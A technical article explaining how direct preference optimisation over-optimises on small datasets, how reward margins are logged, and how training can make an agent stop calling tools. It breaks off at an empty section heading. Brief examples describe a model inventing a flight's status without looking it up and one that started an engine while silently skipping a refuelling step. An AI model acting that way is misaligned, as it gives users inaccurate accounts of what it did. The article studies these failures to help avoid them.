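# Over-optimisation in direct preference optimisation and the loss of tool calling

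## How direct preference optimisation works and how a model calls a tool

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better and one worse. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers first train a separate reward model on human judgements and then train the language model to earn high scores from it. Developers have since applied DPO to agents, which are language models that search, run code or change database records by requesting calls to outside software, known as tools. Training on a small set of pairs can make a model rank the better responses further and further above the worse ones while its performance on actual tasks declines, and a model that used to call its tools may stop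 doing so.

This is hard to detect from a training log. In *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, Tang (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 161 pairs of responses taken from its own attempts at simulated customer-service tasks, and compared sixteen combinations of settings. One run ended with a reward margin of 5.05 (roughly, how far training had pulled the better responses ahead of the worse ones) and a preference accuracy of 0.94 (the share of pairs ranked correctly). The run that Tang deployed had a margin of only 2.83 and an accuracy of 0.93. Yet the deployed run raised the average task score from 0.338 to 0.355, while the run with the higher margin showed what Tang calls catastrophic forgetting on airline and retail tasks.

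Tang does not report how often the failed model called its tools, so this example is illustrative. A customer asks whether a flight is still on time. Before training, the model requests a lookup in the flight database. After training, with the same database available, it replies in fluent prose that the flight is on schedule without looking anything up.

### Preference pairs, the reference model and the objective

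A preference pair is one prompt with two responses, the chosen and the rejected. OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization*, a guide for users of its fine-tuning service, gives an example in which the user asks how cold San Francisco is today. The chosen response forecasts morning clouds, a high near 68°F and a low around 57°F, while the rejected one says only that it is not particularly cold. The label records which response is better, but not how much better or whether either response is good.

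DPO also needs a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the model from before DPO. Training measures every change in probability against this copy. TRL, an open-source training library, uses the starting model as the reference unless the user supplies another, according to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*. When the model that generated the pairs is not available, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the chosen responses, so that the reference is closer to the model that generated them.

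The objective behind the method is the standard one from reinforcement learning with human feedback. Write x for the prompt, y for a response, π(y|x) for the probability that the trained model gives the response, π_ref(y|x) for the same probability under the reference model, and r(x, y) for the reward. The aim is to maximise

average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term penalises the trained model for drifting from the reference model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over the responses that the trained model produces, and it is zero when the two models are identical. Beta (β) sets the strength of the penalty. In the ideal solution, a high beta keeps the model near the reference, and OpenAI's guide describes high values, on its scale of 0 to 2, as the conservative choice. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty is needed because a reward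 model is accurate only on text like its training data, and because without the penalty the language model may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

### How DPO does without a reward model

The derivation begins with an assumption about how people choose. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of comparisons, the probability that a judge prefers the response y_w to the response y_l depends only on the difference between their rewards:

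P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For any given reward, the objective above has an exact solution. The ideal model takes the reference model's probabilities and reweights them by the exponential of the reward:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is why this formula, though long familiar, had been of little practical use. Rafailov and colleagues turned it round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

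r(x, y) = β · log[ π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β · log Z(x)

The awkward term now depends on the prompt alone. It is the same for both responses in a pair, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference, so it cancels. What remains contains nothing but probabilities that the two language models can supply. Putting the model under training in place of the ideal one, and asking for the parameters that make the recorded preferences most probable, gives the DPO loss:

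loss = −log σ( β · [ log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ] ), averaged over all pairs

Here y_w is the chosen response and y_l is the rejected one. Training becomes classification on a fixed set of pairs, with no reward model and no text generation.

Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight that depends on how well the model already ranks the pair. The weight is one half at the start, approaches one for a pair ranked in the wrong order, and falls to about 0.007 once β times the bracket reaches 5. It never reaches zero, so on pairs that the model can rank perfectly, increasing the separation always lowers the loss further. The equivalence with the penalised objective holds for the ideal solution and does not guarantee the result of a run of a hundred steps on 161 pairs.

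### What a training log records

A response's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments that a model generates one at a time. The values here use natural logarithms, so their unit is the nat. Suppose beta is 0.1, and the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected response −42. After some training, the model being trained gives them −38 and −50.

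| Quantity | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | a response's log-probability under the trained model minus its log-probability under the reference model | chosen +2, rejected −8 |
| Log-ratio gap | chosen log-ratio minus rejected log-ratio | 10 nats |
| Implicit reward | beta times the log-ratio; for the chosen response, the chosen reward | chosen +0.2, rejected −0.8 |
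| Reward margin | chosen reward minus rejected reward, which equals beta times the log-ratio gap | 1.0 |
| Preference accuracy | share of pairs whose reward margin is positive | this pair counts as correct |

The loss on this pair has dropped from 0.69, its value when the two models are identical, to 0.31. It would have dropped by the same amount if the chosen response had fallen to −45 and the rejected one to −57, since the gap would again be 10. Researchers call such a fall in the chosen response's probability "likelihood displacement".

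Preference accuracy counts a pair as correct whether the margin is 0.01 or 10, which helps to explain why the two runs in Tang's study differ by only a hundredth on this measure. It also doesn't show which response the model would produce. Suppose the reference model gives a correct tool call a probability of 0.1% and a particular prose answer 20%, and training moves these to 1% and 15%. The log-ratio gap is 2.6 nats, so the pair counts as correct, but the model is still fifteen times as likely to write the prose answer.

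The reward margin alone does not show how far a model has moved, because training software commonly logs rewards as log-ratios multiplied by beta. Hugging Face documents that TRL does this. In a forum thread on *DPO* metrics, a user reported a chosen reward that rose to 15 and a rejected reward that fell to −35. That margin of 50 means a log-ratio gap of 500 nats if beta was 0.1, but 100 nats if beta was 0.5.

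Published figures can leave the same doubt. Tang's formula for the reward omits beta. If the logged numbers follow that formula, the failed run's margin of 5.05 is a gap of 5.05 nats, and training shifted the odds between chosen and rejected by a factor of about 160. If the software had already multiplied the numbers by the run's beta of 0.15, the gap is nearly 34 nats and the factor has fifteen digits. The failed run's gap is 1.8 times that of the deployed run, whose beta was 0.20, if the logged numbers exclude beta, and 2.4 times if they include it.

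Other training tools, including the open code of the research institute Ai2, record much the same numbers, but tools may calculate them differently even when the names are similar. The DPO guide from Thinking Machines, an AI company that offers a training service, defines the margin as the average difference between chosen and rejected rewards. Its sample log shows rewards of 0.0536 and 0.0322, a difference of about 0.021, but a margin of 0.0021. Multiplying the difference by an extra beta of 0.1 would give that margin.

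### How a model calls a tool

A language model only generates text, so it "cannot actually call the tool itself," as Hugging Face's *Tool use* puts it. A tool call is text in an agreed format, which software outside the model reads and carries out. The developer first describes each available function in the prompt. In the guide's example, the function is get_current_temperature, and the description gives its purpose and its two arguments, location and unit. When the user asks for the temperature in Paris, the model generates an opening marker, a short structured record with the function's name and the arguments "Paris, France" and "celsius", and a closing marker. The software finds this record, runs the function and adds the result, 22, to the conversation as a message from the tool. The model then generates a reply telling the user that it is 22°C in Paris.

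Tool-call formats differ between model families. For Gemma 4, Google's *Appel de fonction avec Gemma 4* shows a different opening marker, followed by the word "call", the function's name and the arguments in braces. According to *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026), when a model has a dedicated opening marker, whether it calls a tool depends on whether that marker is its top prediction for the first token of its response.

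Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, measure how likely a model is to call a tool by the log-probability that its response starts with the opening marker. This takes a single pass through the model, with no generation, and ranks questions well by how likely a call is. Some calls begin partway through a response, so they count real calls when they need an absolute rate. Before any intervention, those rates range from 0.07 for a small Qwen model to 0.83 for a larger one in the same family.

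DPO's loss adds up log-probabilities over a whole response, but the model decides whether to call a tool at the opening marker, which is only one of dozens or hundreds of terms in that sum. Training can increase the reward margin by changing the wording of a sentence or the arguments of a call, so the margin doesn't show whether the marker's own probability has changed.

### Correct abstention and over-abstention

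The annotator instructions in *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describe when an agent should choose each of the four options it has at every turn. The agent should call a tool when that is the appropriate next step and it has the necessary arguments. It should ask for more information when the user has left out something essential. It should decline when it lacks the ability or access and further detail would not help. It should answer directly when the conversation so far or general knowledge is enough.

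Not every test covers all four. *RealControlBench* (2026) covers only calling, asking and declining. Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025), in *When2Call*, include the direct answer, but every question they wrote requires a tool, so answering directly is always wrong. They acknowledge that real use is less clear-cut, since a model may be able to do a calculation unaided but still do better with a calculator.

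Correct abstention means making no call when none is warranted and responding appropriately instead. *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (2026) describes two tests of Qwen3-8B in a simulated car. In one, the user asked for the tank to be filled without giving an amount, and the model correctly asked how many litres. In the other, the researchers had removed the refuelling function, and the user asked for the tank to be filled and the engine started. The model started the engine without mentioning the refuelling it had skipped. This was not correct abstention, even though the model made no improper call. *AgentAbstain* (2026) similarly requires an agent to acknowledge when its tools cannot do the job, and does not accept a workaround or a claim of success instead.

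Developers have good reason to train models not to call tools when they shouldn't. When Ross and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct questions but no tools, it chose a tool call 67% of the time. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a technical report on an open model, found that a small amount of DPO cut the rate of calls to undeclared tools from 8.33% to 0.7% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, while the score rose from 65.15 to 69.19.

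Over-abstention is the opposite error, in which the model does not call an available tool that the task needs. It may instead decline, ask for details it already has, or answer from memory. The last is the hardest for a user to notice. Chen and colleagues tested a small Qwen model with a search tool on questions about obscure entities. It almost never searched and answered 29% correctly. After they added a fixed vector to its internal activations to make it call tools more readily, it made about 1.1 searches per question and answered 56% correctly.

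The total number of tool calls can fall because a model makes fewer unnecessary calls or because it skips calls it needs to make, which is over-abstention. A model that never calls a tool would do well on a test made up entirely of requests that its tools cannot fulfil. Over-abstention shows up in the needed-call rate, the share of tasks requiring a tool on which the model calls one.

The same distinction applies to the training pairs. In *The Reasoning Trap* (2025), the chosen response is a correct call when the required tool is present and an honest abstention when it is missing. The rejected response is an invented call or a needless refusal. OpenAI's weather example, by contrast, has an empty list of tools and a chosen response with a detailed forecast for today. The example is harmless as an illustration of file format and tone, but similar pairs in an agent's training set would reward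 the model for inventing information it should look up.

### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation occurs when a model keeps improving on its training objective but gets worse at the real task. The idea comes from research on learned reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) optimised language models against an imperfect reward model and found that the score from a "gold" model, which stood in for human judges, first rose and then fell. They connect this with Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance, and more data improved gold scores. That threshold is specific to their set-up, which used synthetic labels and GPT-3 models, so the exact number does not apply to DPO, but 161 pairs is far below it.

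DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so the margin on a fixed set of preference pairs serves as the proxy, and success at the agent's real tasks serves as the gold score. Showing over-optimisation requires two points on the same training path, the later one with more progress on the objective and less success at the task. A bad result after DPO is not enough, because it can have other causes. An early adapter of Tang's (a small set of extra weights trained on top of the model) lowered the task score from 0.349 to 0.296, which Tang attributes to a planning prompt that was present in use but absent in training. Two of Tang's other runs come close to the comparison needed, since they share a beta and a learning rate and differ in length. From the 100-step run to the 150-step run, the margin rose from 2.83 to 3.93 and the score on banking tasks fell from 0.07 to 0.01. This is worth following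 up, but it is weak evidence because the banking score was already very low and the study had too few repeated runs.

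## Theory: why reward margins grow on a small dataset and what beta changes

Tang's 150-step run ended with a higher reward margin than the 100-step run at the same beta and learning rate, and a longer run would probably have raised it again. When a model can rank every pair in its dataset correctly, the DPO loss keeps falling as the margins grow, so no finite margin minimises it. Beta, which is meant to keep the model near the reference, can't limit this growth. It only changes how fast the margin grows and how far the model has moved from the reference when the logged margin reaches a given value.

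### Unanimous labels and infinite rewards

Suppose ten judges compare the same two responses and eight prefer the first. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward difference that makes these votes most probable is log(8/2), about 1.39, because σ(1.39) = 0.8. A larger difference would fit the eight votes better but the two dissenting votes much worse. In DPO the reward difference is beta times the log-ratio gap, so the best-fitting gap is 13.9 nats if beta is 0.1 and 2.8 nats if beta is 0.5. Here a higher beta keeps the model closer to the reference, as expected from the derivation.

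Now suppose all ten judges prefer the first response. Because no judge dissents, every increase in the reward difference improves the fit, so the best-fitting difference is infinite, and dividing it by beta still gives infinity. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) made this the centre of their critique of DPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. They write τ for the strength of the KL penalty, which is the same quantity as beta. If one response always beats the other, the optimal model gives the losing response a probability of zero for every value of τ, so the penalty has no effect.

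The true preference need not be so one-sided. Azar and colleagues consider a case where 80% of judges would prefer the first response but the dataset holds only a few of their votes. The chance that all the votes agree is 11% with ten votes and 52% with three. Most preference datasets contain only one vote per pair, which makes agreement certain. A mild preference therefore affects the loss in the same way as an overwhelming one.

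More votes might not help with tool-calling data, because developers often build these pairs by rule, as in *The Reasoning Trap*, and any competent judge would agree with the label. The preference is therefore close to deterministic, and the rejected response should be improbable. But the loss keeps rewarding further separation long after the rejected response's probability has become negligible, and every further update changes weights that the model also uses for other prompts.

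A separate reward model faces the same infinite target. Azar and colleagues argue that conventional reinforcement learning from human feedback is more robust because developers regularise the reward model, so it never reaches that target. The language model then trains against finite rewards, which allows the KL penalty to work. DPO removes the reward model and so loses this accidental protection. Azar and colleagues prove a version of the formal equivalence between the two methods, but it doesn't cover cases where the best-fitting rewards run off to infinity. They exclude those cases by assuming that best-fitting rewards exist.

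Azar and colleagues also tested the argument in a small experiment with three possible responses, no prompt and three recorded comparisons, in which A beat B, B beat C and A beat C. They trained for 18,000 steps, repeated each setting ten times, and varied τ. DPO put all its probability on A at every value of τ. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), their proposed alternative loss, stayed near the reference when τ was high. Because the model had only three parameters and took 18,000 steps to fit three comparisons, the experiment shows the result of long training with DPO but not how soon a language model would reach it. Azar and colleagues accept that stopping early can limit the effect.

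### Few pairs and many passes

The argument depends on the model being able to rank every pair correctly at once, which a large network can almost certainly do on a small dataset. Close to the reference model, the gap on each pair changes roughly in proportion to the change in the weights, so each pair has a direction of weight change that raises its gap. If there are fewer pairs than weights, and no pair's direction is a linear combination of the others', then one direction raises every gap together, and moving twice as far along it doubles them all.

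Training only a small adapter does not change this. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) trained adapters that added between 0.5% and 1.5% to the number of parameters. For an 8-billion-parameter model, that is at least 40 million trainable parameters, compared with the 161 pairs Tang had.

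Pairs limit each other's gaps only when they conflict. A large dataset may contain many similar requests where some labels favour a short reply and others a long one. If the model cannot tell these requests apart, their labels act like the eight votes against two, and the best gap is finite. Such conflicts are rarer in a small dataset, and the model has ample capacity to memorise the exceptions.

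Reward margins also grow on a small dataset because the model trains on the same pairs repeatedly. With batches of eight pairs, 100 training steps make about five passes through a dataset of 161 pairs, but cover just over 1% of a dataset of 60,000. During the first pass, the margin on a new pair comes from what the model learned on other pairs, so it measures generalisation. From the second pass on, part of the margin comes from memorising the pair itself, but training logs record the margin under the same name in both cases.

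How fast the margin grows can be worked out for a single pair under two simplifying assumptions: each update is proportional to the gradient, and the gap always responds equally strongly to a change in the weights. The number of small steps needed to reach a reward margin m is then proportional to

(m + e^m − 1) / β²

At a fixed beta, reaching a margin of 5 takes 56 times as many steps as reaching 1, and reaching 10 takes 145 times as many as reaching 5. The margin has no upper limit, but it grows roughly with the logarithm of the training time. Beta also affects the number of steps, through the gradient.

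### The gradient weight and the two readings of beta

Write g for the log-ratio gap on one pair. The loss on that pair is −log σ(βg), and differentiating it gives the strength with which training pushes the gap up:

weight = β · σ(−βg)

The sigmoid is the weight already described. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of the method without this weight can make the language model degenerate. The factor of β in front comes from the chain rule and matters when comparing runs with different values of β.

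| Log-ratio gap (nats) | Margin, beta 0.1 | Weight, beta 0.1 | Margin, beta 0.5 | Weight, beta 0.5 | Steps to reach this gap at beta 0.5, relative to beta 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.25 | – |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.038 | 2.5 | 0.038 | half as many |
| 10 | 1 | 0.027 | 5 | 0.003 | 2.2 times as many |
| 20 | 2 | 0.012 | 10 | 0.00002 | 105 times as many |
| 50 | 5 | 0.0007 | 25 | 0.000000000007 | 19 million times as many |

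At the start, the push is five times as strong with a beta of 0.5 as with 0.1. The two are equal at a gap of about 5 nats, and by 20 nats the push with a beta of 0.1 is about 500 times as strong. In the last column, which applies the one-pair formula above, the run with the higher beta has the larger gap until both reach about 7.6 nats. After that, the run with the lower beta has the larger gap, and the difference keeps growing.

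This explains why two papers disagree about beta. Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, treats a larger beta as "higher alignment pressure" because beta multiplies the preference term in the loss. Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, says a larger beta makes updates more conservative and a smaller one makes them more aggressive. Rho's description fits the ideal solution. If the true reward difference between two responses is 1, the ideal gap is 10 nats at a beta of 0.1 and only 2 nats at 0.5. Pollanen's description fits the first steps of training, when the gaps are still small. Pollanen is mistaken, however, in writing that common derivations make beta inversely related to the strength of staying close to the reference, because beta multiplies the KL penalty in the derivation.

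In the simple model, a higher beta widens the gap more in a short, gentle run but limits it in a long run over few pairs. However, most developers train language models with Adam, an optimiser that divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes. Multiplying every gradient by five leaves Adam's steps almost unchanged, so most of the early advantage of a high beta disappears. More of the later slowdown remains, at least in a short run, because Adam's usual settings average over about a thousand steps. After 150 steps, the average still includes the large gradients from the start, so the small late gradients produce small steps. Under Adam, a higher beta should therefore restrain the gap from quite early on.

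In a much longer run, the early gradients have little effect on Adam's running average. Adam then scales up the later, smaller gradients, so the margin's growth slows less. This rescaling, together with large learning rates, may help explain the margin of 50 that the forum user reported. Under the one-pair formula, reaching a margin of 50 would take more than 10^19 times as many steps as reaching a margin of 5.

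### Converting a logged margin

A higher beta can keep the gap smaller and still produce a larger logged margin, because the margin is the gap multiplied by beta. A margin of 5 means a gap of 50 nats at a beta of 0.1 but only 10 nats at 0.5. The loss on the pair is 0.0067 in both cases, so the difference doesn't show in the loss or the preference accuracy. Anyone comparing runs with different betas has to divide each margin by its beta first.

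In Pollanen's sweep over beta, which model separated the responses more depends on whether the reported margins include beta. After 200 steps, the final margin of the Mistral-7B model was 1.4 at a beta of 0.0005 and 8.3 at a beta of 0.1. If those figures include beta, as the logs of the TRL library do, the gaps were 2,800 nats and 83 nats, and the model with the higher beta had separated the responses far less. If the figures leave beta out, that model had separated them more.

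Under the Bradley–Terry model, a given margin implies the same preference probability whatever the value of beta. A margin of 5 corresponds to a 99.3% chance that a judge would prefer the chosen response. If the true figure is 80%, a margin of 1.39 is enough, and any margin above that is overconfident. IPO's target is lower still, at a margin of 0.5, which is a gap of 5 nats at a beta of 0.1.

### Responses that the data leave out

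Even a moderate gap leaves most of the model's behaviour undetermined, since it fixes only the ratio between two probabilities. Suppose a model can give three responses, A, B and C, and the reference model gives each a probability of one third. The dataset compares only A and B, and the gap that fits it best makes A three times as likely as B. All three of these models then have the same loss:

| Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | KL divergence from the reference (nats) |
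|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25% | 0% | 0.54 |
| 30% | 10% | 60% | 0.20 |
| 3% | 1% | 96% | 0.91 |

Rafailov and colleagues started from an objective that would distinguish between them, because its KL penalty averages over everything the trained model produces, including C. The DPO loss does not contain C, so it cannot distinguish between them. Azar and colleagues show in an appendix that a similar example has infinitely many solutions. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that the DPO and IPO losses control the ratio between the two responses but not the distance of either from the reference, and that real datasets almost always contain too few constraints to determine the rest.

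Azar and colleagues also report a training run with an unobserved response, in which the reference model had no effect on DPO at any strength of the penalty. That result is hard to interpret because the two comparisons printed for it are the same pair with opposite labels. With such a tie, the loss does not depend on the third, unobserved response, so training should have left that response's probability roughly unchanged. The appendix example is better evidence.

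In a language model, C stands for every possible reply to the prompt except the two in the pair. Probabilities sum to one, so any probability that A and B lose must go to some of these other replies. Which of them gain depends on how the network generalises, since the DPO loss doesn't determine it. An update that raises the probability of one text also raises the probability of texts the network represents similarly.

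Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use this to distinguish over-optimisation from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted model does badly on new examples of the kind it trained on, whereas an over-optimised model has moved towards responses that nobody compared, so the dataset contains no evidence about whether they are good. As support, they note that over-optimisation is less severe in online methods, which collect new judgements on the model's current responses during training.

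A held-out set of pairs may therefore not reveal over-optimisation, because it usually comes from the same source as the training pairs and omits the same responses. Results from Barla and colleagues are consistent with this. When they trained several models with DPO, the win rate against the starting model rose over the first few passes through the data and then fell sharply. The checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss did not have the best win rate, and higher held-out losses went with better win rates.

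Huang and colleagues also argue that the KL penalty would be too weak even if DPO applied it perfectly. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the ideal model under a KL penalty can multiply a response's probability by as much as e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 for a beta of 0.1 and about 7 for a beta of 0.5. A rare response whose reward is overestimated can therefore become common. Raising beta reduces this danger but also prevents the model from learning what the data do support. In one example they construct, every beta leaves DPO either open to over-optimisation or unacceptably conservative.

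### The formal conditions for over-optimisation

Theorists measure how well a dataset covers a model's behaviour with a coverage coefficient, also called a concentrability coefficient. Write π_data(y|x) for the probability that the process that generated the dataset produces response y to prompt x. The coefficient of a model π is

C(π) = average over prompts of Σ π(y|x)² / π_data(y|x), summed over all responses y

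The coefficient equals 1 if the model responds exactly as the dataset's source does, and it grows as the model assigns more probability to responses that the source rarely produces. Barla and colleagues give an example in which the source produces three responses with probabilities of 0.04, 0.93 and 0.03, and the second response is the best. The coefficient is 1.08 for a model that always gives the second response and 33 for one that always gives the third.

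A theoretical guarantee for a training method bounds how much data it needs to come close to some good model. This amount grows with that model's coefficient (here 1.08) under "single-policy concentrability", and with the largest coefficient of any model that training could produce (here 33) under "all-policy concentrability". Both Barla's and Huang's groups treat a single-policy guarantee as formal proof that a method resists over-optimisation. DPO has only an all-policy guarantee, so it can produce a poor model even when the data cover a good one thoroughly.

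The three-response example shows why. In 20 comparisons drawn from this source, the third response is compared with a different response only about once. It is worse than the second response, but with the rewards that Barla and colleagues chose, it would still win such a comparison about four times in ten. If it wins, it is unbeaten in the dataset, and the DPO loss then falls towards its minimum as all the probability moves to the third response, regardless of what the other comparisons show about the second. When Barla and colleagues tested DPO on this example, it did worse than two methods designed to discount responses that the data cover poorly.

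DPO lacks a single-policy guarantee, which would matter to anyone training an agent. If the reference model generated the pairs, its own coefficient is 1, so with enough data the guarantee implies that training cannot leave the model much worse on average than it started.

Barla and colleagues prove a single-policy guarantee for their own method, PEPO, which trains several DPO-style models on separate parts of the data and favours responses on which they agree. Leaving out logarithmic factors and smaller terms, their theorem says that PEPO's shortfall against any comparison model π* is at most about

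√( C(π*) · e^R · |X| · |A|² / N )

where R is the largest possible reward, |X| is the number of prompts, |A| is the number of possible responses and N is the number of pairs. Only the coefficient of the comparison model appears. The shortfall is in the objective that DPO began with, average reward minus the KL penalty.

The proof relies on strong assumptions. It covers the tabular setting, where there are finitely many prompts and responses and the model can set the probability of each response separately. Labels must follow the Bradley–Terry model, with true rewards between 0 and R, and training may consider only models whose reward margins stay between −2R and 2R. Huang and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for a different change to DPO. Their guarantee allows general classes of models, including neural networks, but it assumes that the reference model generated the pairs, that the class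 contains the ideal model, and that implicit reward margins have a fixed bound.

Both proofs therefore rule out by assumption the unlimited margins that Azar and colleagues describe, yet both still need additional measures to handle poor coverage. Capping the margin would stop the model from pushing the two responses in a pair further apart indefinitely, but it would not provide evidence about responses missing from the dataset.

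The theorem's numerical bound is too loose to be useful for a real language model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^500 possible responses of 100 tokens, and no dataset brings the bound below the largest possible reward. The dependence on coverage still applies, but only as a worst-case result. The lack of a single-policy guarantee means that DPO can fail on some problems, but it does not give the probability of failure on a particular dataset.

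The proofs also do not show which behaviour a model will lose. They bound the average reward, and a drop of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 could mean slightly worse replies everywhere or complete failure on one task in twenty. A model that stopped looking things up could produce either pattern, depending on how often its tasks need a lookup. In the tabular setting, responses are also unrelated to each other, so lowering the probability of one reply has no particular effect on another that begins with the same tool-call marker. In a neural network, the same weights produce the marker in both replies, so an update on one preference pair can change the probability of every call the model might make.

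## Theory and small demonstrations: how a rising margin can lower the probability of a tool call

The reward margin is the difference between the rewards for the chosen and rejected responses, so it can grow while a correct tool call becomes less likely. If training lowers the call's log-probability by 5 nats and the rejected response's by 55, the margin at a beta of 0.1 is 5, but the model is about 150 times less likely to produce the call. Experiments on ordinary text show that chosen responses do become less likely while the loss improves, and theory partly explains why. The same process may make agents skip tool calls, but this is an inference, and it depends on what the preference pairs contain.

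### When the chosen response falls

A single small training step on one pair gives the condition. Write g_w for the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability, which is the direction of weight change that raises it fastest, and g_l for the same gradient of the rejected response. DPO moves the weights along g_w − g_l. To a first approximation, and up to a common positive factor, the log-probabilities change by

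chosen: g_w·g_w − g_w·g_l

rejected: g_w·g_l − g_l·g_l

The gap grows by |g_w − g_l|², which is never negative. The chosen response's probability still falls whenever the overlap g_w·g_l is larger than g_w·g_w. This requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient to be larger. The rejected response is more likely to have the larger gradient if it is longer or already improbable.

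In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) calculated the overlap for a version of Llama 3-8B that had not yet gone through DPO. They used test pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which different language models answer the same prompt and GPT-4 picks the better answer. The overlap was positive for 71.4% of the pairs, so on those pairs lowering the probability of the rejected response also lowers the probability of the chosen one. The chosen response becomes less likely overall only if this effect is larger than the direct increase it gets from DPO. Yang and colleagues attribute the overlap to the similarity of the responses, and they print one pair in which both responses are the single word "Female."

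### One prompt and one-word responses

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, introduced the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses. They call the displacement benign if the probability moves to responses about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

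Earlier papers had blamed limited model capacity, interference between many pairs, or the supervised fine-tuning that usually comes before DPO. To rule out interference, Razin and colleagues trained on one prompt at a time, with single-token responses. Each prompt asked whether the model would say a given statement. After brief supervised fine-tuning, they ran 100 steps of DPO with a beta of 0.1. They repeated each setting with ten randomly chosen prompts and discarded runs in which the loss rose at any step.

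| Model | Chosen over rejected | Largest fall in the chosen token's probability | Token with the largest gain by step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | "Yes" with a leading space, +0.60 |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" with a leading space, +0.44 |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | "Yes" itself, +0.71 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "No" itself, +0.84 |
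| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | "yes" with a leading space, +0.69 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Sure" itself, +0.86 |

The third column gives the drop from a high point to a later low point within a run. In four of the six settings (both Gemma settings, OLMo's "Yes" and Llama's "Sure"), the chosen token still ended above its starting probability. Those four meet the definition of displacement only when measured from the peak, after which the loss kept improving while the chosen token lost probability.

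Training OLMo to prefer "No" over "Never" initially raised the probability of the opposite answer, "Yes", by 0.40 on average after 5 steps. By step 25, "Yes" was no longer among the biggest gainers, and "no" with a leading space had gained 0.90.

Most of the probability that Llama's "Yes" lost went to the same word with different capitalisation or a leading space. Such displacement wouldn't matter to a human reading prose, but it could be harmful in an agent. If probability moved from the opening marker of a tool call to a near-copy of it, the software that looks for tool calls might not recognise the call. This experiment did not test that.

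The probabilities still fell without the supervised fine-tuning, and also when IPO replaced DPO. Under IPO, OLMo's probability of "No" dropped from 0.88 to 0.01. IPO targets a finite gap, so a finite target alone does not prevent displacement, although the target here was very large, at 50 nats.

### Similar representations

A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called the hidden embedding. Every token in the vocabulary has a vector of its own, and the token's score is the dot product of that vector with the hidden embedding. A function called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Razin and colleagues show that, when training on one pair of single tokens, the log-probability of any other token z changes at a rate proportional to

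W_z · (W_chosen − W_rejected) + a term that is the same for every z

where W is a token's vector. An invented example with one-dimensional vectors shows how "Yes" can gain from a preference for "No". Let the vectors be +3 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". The difference between "No" and "Never" is +1, so training moves the hidden embedding upwards, towards "Yes". A move of 0.5 changes the scores by +1.5 for "Yes", −0.5 for "No" and −1 for "Never". "No" has gained half a nat on "Never" and lost 2 nats to "Yes".

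Training also changes the token vectors, and this part of the update pushes the chosen token's probability up. Whether that probability rises overall depends on whether this part outweighs the rest of the update. The theory treats each hidden embedding as a free parameter and describes only the direction of change at one moment in training, not over a whole run.

For responses of many tokens, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H_w be the sum of the hidden embeddings along the chosen response and H_l the same sum for the rejected one. Then

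CHES = H_w·H_l − H_w·H_w

The score has the same form as the gradient condition, and a high score predicts that the chosen response will become less likely. To test this, they sorted pairs from UltraFeedback by score, took five subsets of 512 pairs ranging from the lowest scores to the highest, and trained a separate model on each subset for a single pass. Chosen responses lost more probability in subsets with higher scores, and became more likely in subsets with low scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the drops in probability.

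With a batch size of 32, one pass over 512 pairs is 16 updates, so displacement can happen in a short run. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response also tended to be longer than the chosen one. A pair with a short tool call as the chosen response and a long prose answer as the rejected one fits this pattern, so it may cause displacement even though the two texts look nothing alike.

### Refusals that disappeared after training on refusals

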